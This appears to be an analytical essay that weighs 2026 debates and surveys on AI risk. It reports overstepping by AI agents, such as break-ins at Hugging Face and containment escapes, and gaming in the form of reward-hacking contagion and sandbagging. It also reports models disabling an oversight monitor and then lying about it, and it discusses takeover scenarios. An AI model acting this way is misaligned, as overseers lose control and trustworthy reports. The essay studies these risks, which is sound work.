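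In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a *Noema* essay, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because the system is supposed to be intelligent enough to handle any situation yet unable to see when following a command literally has become absurd. A chess engine can be that literal because someone fixed its goal in advance and it only meets legal positions. In the real world plans keep going wrong, and Archer and Suhendra think general intelligence consists partly in asking whether a plan still makes sense. In their view, language models can't do this because they only continue a story from the inside, and a model that blackmails an employee in a test or breaks into Hugging Face has reached the limits of its generality.

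This is an interesting account of why models misbehave, but it is less reassuring than the title suggests. The Hugging Face agents recognised the problem, at least in words, when they noted in their log that the attack was outside the intended scope, but they carried on. A person can also understand what an employer wants and still steal from the till, so the ability to question a command does not guarantee good motives. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right that a truly general intelligence would see the absurdity and stop, there could still be many years of systems that are general enough to break into a bank but not general enough to ask whether they should. Archer and Suhendra themselves say that AI poses real risks.

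The companies have also struggled to say what kind of failure these incidents were. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), Hall reports that Anthropic disclosed in July three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, and Anthropic at first blamed its operations more than the models' alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, because the internet connection made the break-ins possible but did not force the models to attempt them. Together with the Hugging Face break-in, these cases are strong evidence that present training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the models' goals, because each system was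 trying to finish an assigned task and no published account shows a model with a lasting aim of its own.

### Could a misaligned system gain enough power?

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the concern that AI systems could have bad goals by arguing that nobody would trust a system with important work until it had proved reliable in minor work. They also doubt that agents built to pursue one narrow objective would do well in the open world, and expect such agents to be ineffective more often than dangerous.

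This argument depends on a system having only the power that people choose to give it. In July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet while they were still taking a cybersecurity test. No customer had moved them from small jobs to large ones. A system that can get computers, money or information by hacking can skip some of the steps by which people would otherwise give it more power. Pachocki expects agents to be able to enter all but the most secure infrastructure. He also thinks some will pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. If he is right, lacking a body would limit AI systems less than it seems to.

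A small test can also mislead because agents that behave well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. He recorded his plans in advance (preregistration), so he could not quietly change the question to suit the results. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

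These experiments tested cheating at assigned tasks, so the figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use, let alone how many would join an attempt to seize power. But they fit what happened at Hugging Face, where one stated reason for continuing was that other agents were doing the same. They also weaken the case for building up trust gradually. If a company tests one agent, finds that it almost never cheats, and then sets hundreds of copies to work together, it has not tested the system it is using. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the company should test the whole group, starting with small jobs. That would help, but it would take longer and cost more than testing a single agent.

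The harder case is a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, though they acknowledge that researchers have already seen some of it in leading models. They would also protect power grids and other essential systems so that a misaligned model could do little damage even if it fooled its makers. Pachocki wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe they are being supervised, but he doesn't think developers yet know how to ensure this. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, and Pachocki says much the same of OpenAI's models.

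Security experts disagree about how much ordinary precautions would help. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. He won't predict the future, but he thinks better security may be a more attainable place to start than alignment if the immediate problem is agents touching systems they shouldn't. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, is less sure that familiar methods will be enough. Defenders developed them against human attackers, who have to sleep, and she thinks 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in. Both companies and Anthropic are among more than 100 organisations that have signed OpenAI's open letter calling for joint work on cyberdefence.

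People may also give AI systems power without the systems having to break into anything. Hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, which limits this risk there, but the AI Futures Project expects the decisive users to be governments, armed forces and AI companies. Its members cite a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies that summer. The survey is weaker evidence than the contracts, because asking a chatbot to summarise a memo gives it very little power. Neither shows that anyone has let AI make important decisions alone.

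Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, however, give a strong reason to expect more delegation. If a person has to approve everything an AI system does, the system loses much of its value. They predict that the person will end up approving things without really checking, or that a competitor with fewer safeguards will win the business. They would rely on measures that take less time, such as giving each system only the access it needs and designing it so that people can reverse what it does. Those measures would make it harder for AI systems to gain power, but they work only where somebody adopts them, and the incidents of 2026 happened at companies that know more about AI than almost anyone.

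Pachocki considers the need for defences against dangerous AI the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Defensive AI would have to protect infrastructure and respond to rogue agents in real time, so it would need wide access and could not wait long for human approval. A society could therefore give AI great power for good reasons. He warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and says no AI company has solved alignment well enough to keep increasing the power of its models at full speed for much longer.

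### Could people correct the harm?

People usually respond to a misbehaving machine by switching it off. OpenAI did something similar after a research model gained limited access to the internet, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

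This is evidence for both sides. A leading company failed to contain an unreleased model, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But people noticed, stopped the work for eleven days and changed how they do it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to present the problem as solved. The 35 seconds are also counted from when somebody gives the order. A fast switch is of little use if nobody knows that something is wrong, or if the model has already copied itself to computers that the company doesn't control.

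Known incidents are a biased sample because people can report only what they have noticed. The public record would look much as it does now whether ten models had misbehaved and people had caught them all, or an eleventh had escaped notice. The record does show that people can correct the failures they find, at the present level of AI ability.

Marcus disputes the last premise on different grounds. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, which he does not believe they are, he says someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he thinks people who predict doom know nothing about how war works. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he adds that humans are too resilient, genetically diverse and widely spread to die out easily.

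A common reply is that we can know a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing which moves he will play. This is true of chess, where both players have the same pieces and the rules are fully known. In a war, a clever side can lose because it has too few factories or has misjudged something about the world. The analogy gives reason to expect surprises from a superior opponent, but it can't replace an account of how the opponent would win.

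*AI 2027* describes an AI that releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread quietly through major cities. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines, so the scenario does account for people who live far from cities. It doesn't establish that each step would work, since a story can simply state that a virus infects almost everyone before anybody notices. The plan also requires factories and power stations that run without human workers. An AI that killed people before it had those would soon lose its electricity. Unless robots spread very quickly, the need to automate these facilities first would probably give people time to see the danger coming, although they might welcome the robots for economic reasons.

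Marcus's objection is most effective against extinction in the near future. It does not show that people could always regain control, because a harm can be permanent without killing everyone. Suppose that an AI system controlled the main weapons and communications networks and people on remote islands survived. Humanity would have avoided extinction, but the islanders would have no way to correct anything. Anyone who defends the fourth premise needs only the claim that people could no longer remove the system, which is easier to defend than the claim that it would kill them all. (A slower loss of influence, with no takeover at all, might also be hard to reverse.)

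Marcus calls the AI companies' work irreversible and incredibly dangerous, and wants the public to boycott generative AI. He thinks Coxon is wrong about the timing and exaggerates what AI will soon do. But in a comment quoted by Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he calls Coxon's picture of the companies' thinking "disconcerting (and plausible)". He also blames the warnings of doom for attracting billions of dollars to the companies and concentrating power in their hands. That would be a serious harm, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

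Evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that capable AI agents sometimes do things their developers have tried to train them not to do, including breaking into other organisations' computers. This behaviour still falls far short of catastrophe. The agents cheated or broke in to complete assigned tasks, and no one has shown that a model would pursue a harmful aim for months, hide it from its developers and then defeat a serious attempt to shut it down. A weaker system would probably fail at this, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence about what more capable ones would do. Much depends on whether alignment improves as fast as ability. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress in alignment may not stay far enough ahead of the models' growing intelligence.

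## In what sense are the dangers of AI not yet understood?

Pachocki cannot say whether alignment will keep ahead of capabilities, and much of the dispute about AI's dangers stems from similar gaps in knowledge. "Nobody understands the risks" can mean that people don't know how AI models work inside, what future models will be able to do, how society will respond to them, or how likely each harm is. Progress on one of these questions does not necessarily bring progress on the others. For example, someone who fully understood how a model works inside would still not know whether hospitals will buy it.

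### How models work inside

According to Amodei, when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, its developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. They can look up all the billions of numbers inside the model, but they can't explain how those numbers produce its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to the way a model spreads what it has learned across a great many artificial neurons, so researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain these inner workings, still relies on major simplifying assumptions. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target, which nobody can yet do for AI.

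Two leading teams have scaled back their hopes of fully explaining how AI models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models into understandable parts and working out how they interact. Over the past year it has turned towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Anthropic's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning, the simplest way to check on it, may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

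Partial methods for interpreting models are improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in English. The second tries to recreate the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. When the team checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. However, the training does not guarantee that the descriptions are faithful, so the team confirmed its findings by other means. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools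 but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a more hopeful view. Many researchers came to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of the muddle in one early image model on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. He calls his broader conclusion a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to helps a great deal but doesn't settle what the whole network will do.

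People can sometimes judge a danger without understanding its mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, because they could see what it did to patients. Developers can judge AI this way only if its behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in use. A pill does not act differently because it is in a trial, but models can increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave differently as a result. Not understanding the inner workings is therefore a more serious problem for AI than it was for aspirin.

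### What future models will be able to do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They range from a halt to an acceleration, and the OECD considers them all plausible. Passenger aircraft are a precedent for a halt, since they became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

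The assessment covers evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date. Experts in one forecasting study gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027. An OpenAI model has since solved the far harder Navier–Stokes problem. The experts rightly expected major progress, but apparently not this much so soon. This miss is a reason to take the faster scenarios seriously, though it doesn't prove that the next forecast will also be too cautious.

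Individual abilities can also appear suddenly. Models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Someone who had tested the same models only with ordinary prompts would have underestimated them.

It is much easier to show through testing that an AI model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing time or different tools. In some experiments, models have scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Tests that find no risks are therefore weak evidence that the risks are low.

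### How society will respond

Knowing exactly what AI models will be able to do in 2030 would not be enough to predict how people will use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. This includes jobs where AI would help workers as well as jobs where it would replace them, so it is not a forecast of unemployment. Unemployment also depends on how fast companies adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear.

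Even basic data on how much people in each occupation use AI are scarce, especially outside the United States, so most studies rely instead on measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. Workers' own impressions are a poor substitute. In one study, experienced software developers believed that the AI tools of the time were making them more productive, but the tools slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks.

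Researchers know little about how criminals use AI either. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described a "striking dearth of knowledge" on the subject. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, takes its cases from news reports, so it contains only the cases that journalists found and chose to report.

Some of this ignorance comes from secrecy. AI companies know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development, and how their unreleased models did in internal tests, but outsiders mostly don't. Fixing this doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, and China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that increase disclosure.

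### The evidence dilemma

All these gaps make it hard to estimate how likely a harm is. For loss of control, researchers would need to know what future models can do, whether the models will use those abilities against people's wishes, and how much access people will have given them. Laboratory experiments help a little. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models that behave this way in experiments have usually failed in basic ways or been caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the evidence is too thin to show whether such behaviour will lead to a real loss of control as models improve.

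The assessment calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The dilemma applies to jobs as well, because evidence about employment will probably arrive gradually, without a clear signal of when to respond. By design, the assessment recommends no policies, so it leaves open which mistake is worse. That depends on how much harm each would do and whether anyone could undo it.

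### Speculative risk and the asteroid

Narayanan and Kapoor think that uncertainty about an AI catastrophe differs in kind from uncertainty about a war. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Unless someone intervened, the asteroid's course already determined whether it would hit. The 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and better measurements settled the question. This is epistemic uncertainty, which research can remove. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years at 10%, better measurements can't settle the question, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call this stochastic uncertainty.

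Their category of speculative risk rests on this distinction, since it covers dangers that research could show to pose no risk. They include catastrophic misalignment because the argument for it depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate. A collision with the asteroid YR4 was also a speculative risk in this sense, so the word does not mean far-fetched.

The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction. It replies that someone with complete foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war, like that of an AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%. Facts that nobody yet knows could be decisive in both cases, such as whether China's president plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. In one well-known exchange, their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed by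 a factor of ten. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but sees only a difference of degree.

The reply shows that the categories overlap, but it is still useful to know whether evidence could answer a question. A bigger difficulty is that catastrophic misalignment belongs partly in both. Research could discover whether a training method gives models the goals their developers intend, but whether every company will use that method and test it properly before a release depends on decisions nobody has made yet. So even a complete technical solution could leave a risk that resembled nuclear war more than an asteroid. Researchers also have to study today's models to learn about later ones, so their evidence about later models is indirect.

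YR4 is in any case a poor example for anyone who wants to set speculative risks aside. Suppose that an impact would cost 100 units, and that a mission certain to deflect the asteroid would cost 1 unit. At a 2% chance of impact, the expected costs are:

Do nothing: 0.02 × 100 = 2

Send the mission at once: 1

Observe first, and send the mission only if necessary: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

Sending the mission at once is better than doing nothing, even though there is a 98% chance that there is no danger. Observing first is better still, and worth paying up to 0.98 units for, if the answer comes in time to launch. If the 2% reflected true randomness, no observation would help, and the sensible choice would be to pay for the mission. The possibility that the true risk is zero therefore makes research more valuable, but it is no reason to ignore the danger in the meantime.

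Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. Governments would fund research on risks, including joint projects between researchers with opposing views, and judge other policies partly on how much evidence they would produce. The AI Futures Project reads the essay as telling governments to neglect speculative risks, but acknowledges that this is never explicit in the essay. How to act before the research succeeds remains in dispute.

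The AI Futures Project offers Covid-19 as an example of that period. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. The growthers were right. The group concedes that a critic could point to scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it objects to people who respond to great uncertainty by acting as if they were certain of safety. That objection is fair, but the Covid comparison makes the case look easier than it is, because by March 2020 doctors could count the patients and see how fast the numbers were growing, and nobody has a similar count for catastrophic misalignment.

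### Can anyone put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, there are two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from the records of many similar drivers, who form a reference class. A poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from a precise model, because the deck and the rules are known. AI catastrophe has no useful reference class and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely.

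Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's 2% chance of impact from the laws of motion and the known errors in their measurements. Nobody can calculate the risk of misalignment this way, so an AI researcher's estimate of 2% deserves far less trust than an astronomer's.

But the same criticism applies to nuclear war, as the AI Futures Project points out. One nuclear conflict in 80 years is a very small reference class, and no reasonable forecaster would stick to that base rate if a president announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war and pressed the button. Governments work hard to prevent nuclear war even though they have no sound figure for its probability. Nuclear weapons already exist and superintelligence does not, which is a good reason to be less confident about AI, but not a reason to think the risk is small.

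A minister who won't estimate the risk of catastrophe must still decide whether to spend money on reducing it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing would help. A rough range is often enough to decide. Suppose that estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, and that the catastrophe would cost 100 units. A measure that cost 0.05 units and was certain to prevent it would be worth buying at any probability in the range, since even at 0.1% the expected loss is 0.1 units. If the measure cost 5 units, it would be worth buying only above 5%, so the range would be too wide to settle the decision.

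Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a shaky estimate might justify paying for defences but not requiring developers to obtain a licence. This is a serious principle, and it explains why the quality of the estimate matters more for some policies than for others. Following it would be harmful, though, if the danger was real and only a restriction could stop it.

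### Is weak evidence of a harm a sign that it is unlikely?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) ranks the dangers of AI by how much evidence supports them. Level 1, the observable risks, contains labour displacement, the amplification of bias and the concentration of power. Level 2, the speculative risks, contains misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He lists the current impact of both Level 2 risks as "None observed", and he wants governments to concentrate on Level 1.

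El Louadi also responds to the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement in 1965. Sixty years later nobody had seen it happen, and El Louadi argues that this long absence should make people more skeptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

He is right that missing evidence can count. If a danger would probably have shown some sign by now, the lack of any sign makes it less likely. How much less depends on how probable a sign was. Suppose that someone starts out 20% confident that a danger is real, and that a false alarm would produce no signs at all. If a real danger had a 90% chance of showing itself by now, their confidence should fall to about 2%:

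(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If it had only a 10% chance of showing itself, their confidence should hardly change:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

Good's process needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of those sixty years no computer came close. The process could not have begun in 1985 whether or not Good was right, so its absence then is almost no evidence against him. El Louadi gave better evidence in 2025, writing that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles and that human researchers had come up with every major advance in model design since 2023. But if the absence of early signs can lower an estimate of the danger, their appearance must be able to raise it. METR has since attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, and agents have broken into other organisations'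 computers. Neither is a runaway process or a catastrophe, but both are the kind of early sign whose absence El Louadi relied on.

The historical record cannot include a case of human extinction, because no one would survive to record it. Evidence about the risk has to come from earlier and smaller failures.

### Do economic forecasts deserve the same doubt?

El Louadi lists labour displacement as a current impact of AI and supports this with a figure of more than 300 million jobs at risk. That figure is a forecast, because a job at risk is one that AI might eliminate. The observed effects are much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment.

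His argument from missing evidence also counts against the worst economic forecasts. People have feared permanent mass unemployment from machines since the early nineteenth century, and it has not come. Those machines were in wide use the whole time, so this is stronger evidence than sixty years without a runaway AI. Korinek and others who expect worse this time can reply that no earlier machine could learn a new job as quickly as a person. That is a good reply, but like the defence of Good's idea, it relies on the past being a poor guide when the relevant machine did not yet exist. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about jobs should also accept it about loss of control.

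Permanent mass unemployment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk. Research may establish whether AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than people, and if it can't, the risk may be zero. There are no past cases to estimate the risk from, and economists' models depend on assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

Ranking harms by evidence therefore separates small harms from large ones more than it separates economic harms from the rest. People have seen weaker hiring of young workers and AI agents breaking into computers without permission, but not AI putting half the workforce out of a job or taking control of a country. Economists do have an advantage with medium-sized harms, because records of past recessions and displaced workers give them some basis for predicting a rise in unemployment of a few percentage points. They also get new employment figures every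 month regardless of what AI companies disclose, while much of the best evidence about misalignment stays inside those companies.

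## How do experts rank the dangers, and why do they disagree?

Direct evidence is thin, so researchers can ask specialists what they expect. The answers are opinions, and people dispute whether the probabilities they give mean much, but they do show whether those who study AI's dangers rank economic disruption above catastrophe. The specialists' reasons also suggest what evidence might bring the two sides closer.

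*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, ranging from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025, each expert rated the risks and could explain the ratings. In October and again in November, the experts saw the others' ratings and explanations and could revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the group. The explanations also help when two experts disagree only because they read a definition differently.

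For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

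| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | roughly 11–19% | 11% |

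The brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the average answer. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. It includes harm from misuse, misalignment or accidents, so it overlaps with two other rows. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems.

The range for inequality and unemployment is an inference, because the paper's text gives only the figure with mitigations. The chance should be at least as high without them, but probably no higher than about 19%. Saeri and colleagues list the four risks whose chances fell most with mitigations, and inequality and unemployment is not among them. The smallest of those four falls was 8 percentage points, so the fall for inequality and unemployment was probably no larger.

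Under business as usual, the panel rated job losses and inequality below dangerous capabilities and weapons. With mitigations, it rated the economic risk within a point of both and slightly above misalignment. It rated power centralisation, which people who worry about economic and social harm also tend to stress, highly in both scenarios. These results give some support to the view that economic and social dangers deserve as much attention as deadly ones, but they don't show that the economic dangers are greater. The differences are also small compared with the confidence intervals.

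Some experts expected ordinary mitigations to do little about inequality and power. One called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and a safety filter on a model doesn't change who owns it. But the figures are weaker evidence for this view than they appear. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation falls from 18% to 11%, or by about two fifths, and the chance from dangerous capabilities falls by a little over two fifths. The fall in percentage points is larger for dangerous capabilities mostly because the initial estimate was higher. The researchers also described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary standards.

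### What counts as a catastrophe?

This study counted any of several harms as a catastrophe, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to choose the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a risk could count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone.

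One expert objected that this made the question about jobs "severely flawed". Suppose that a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year:

Lost earnings: 1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

That would put the world at the threshold of catastrophe even if most of the engineers later found good jobs and everyone else benefited from cheaper software, because the scale counts losses without subtracting gains. A loss of $100 billion is also only an eighth of what the largest data-centre companies looked set to invest in 2026. It would be terrible for the people who bore it, but far less serious than mass death or the collapse of major institutions.

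Treating the two thresholds as equal also implies a price for a human life:

$100 billion ÷ 1,000,000 deaths = $100,000 per death

US regulators typically value preventing a death at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, a million deaths would be as bad as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Any scale that covers both money and lives has to compare them, but this one makes it much easier for an economic risk to count as catastrophic. The 11% for inequality and unemployment and the 12% for weapons may therefore describe events of very different size.

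The scale has no separate level for extinction. An event that killed two million people and one that killed everyone would both count as catastrophic, so we can't tell from the panel's answers whether economic disruption is a greater danger than extinction.

Average severity is an even less reliable guide. On the scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, while false information came fifth with 3.44. These near-ties can hide enormous differences, because each step up the scale stands for a much larger harm. Imagine one risk that is certain to reach level 3, which covers up to 99 deaths, and another that is equally likely to do almost nothing or to reach level 5:

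Average score of the steady risk: 3

Average score of the all-or-nothing risk: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3

The scores are the same, but the steady risk kills fewer than 100 people, while the all-or-nothing risk kills at least 500,000 on average.

The headline finding was that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. If they were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be very high:

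1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, since they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the chance of the most likely catastrophe. A large financial loss would be enough to count as a catastrophe, so even that figure is less alarming than it seems.

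MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right for a catastrophe that kills a million people, but less obvious for a $100 billion loss spread over the world economy, which a government might accept in return for larger benefits. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, was more cautious about the figures, telling Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

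### Who were the experts?

The panel consisted of people who already worked on the dangers of AI, with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than colleagues who don't. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America.

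Experts also gave probabilities only for the risks they said they knew about. Of these, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 66 in inequality and employment. Some belonged to several groups, but comparing the estimates for jobs and weapons still partly means comparing two sets of people. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, every risk looks worse than it would to a single panel that judged them all. For example, only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm from AI, and they put the chance of catastrophe with mitigations at 12%, the same as the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Few people outside that group would expect data centres' energy use to be as dangerous as AI-designed weapons over five years.

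Another question avoids this problem because it asked every expert to choose the three risks that worried them most from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice that share, and nearly three quarters of the experts left it out. Inequality and unemployment did not make the top five. This is probably the fairest comparison in the study, and it shows no consensus that either jobs or mass death is the main danger. The question also didn't define "worried", so some experts may have chosen the most likely harms and others the largest.

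The fieldwork ended in November 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. The same people might answer differently now, though their estimates wouldn't necessarily all move in the same direction. Unemployment, for instance, has stayed low.

### Why are the forecasting tournaments' figures so much lower?

In a forecasting tournament, participants compete by giving probabilities for future events. One early tournament on threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023. According to Saeri and colleagues, its forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Those forecasts predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are now mostly useful as a record of how people saw the danger then.

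The 3% chance covers the rest of the century and the 21.5% chance covers five years, so the two can't be compared directly. If the danger were spread evenly over the roughly fifteen five-year periods left in the century, each would have a chance of about 0.2%, though the danger might instead rise steeply as AI improves. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the top of that range.

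Much of the gap must come from the definition of catastrophe. The tournaments required about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and did not count financial losses alone. Estimates are closer when the thresholds are closer. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, and cite a question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. A factor of ten is still a loose match, since a panel estimate of 20% would be within that range of a 2% forecast.

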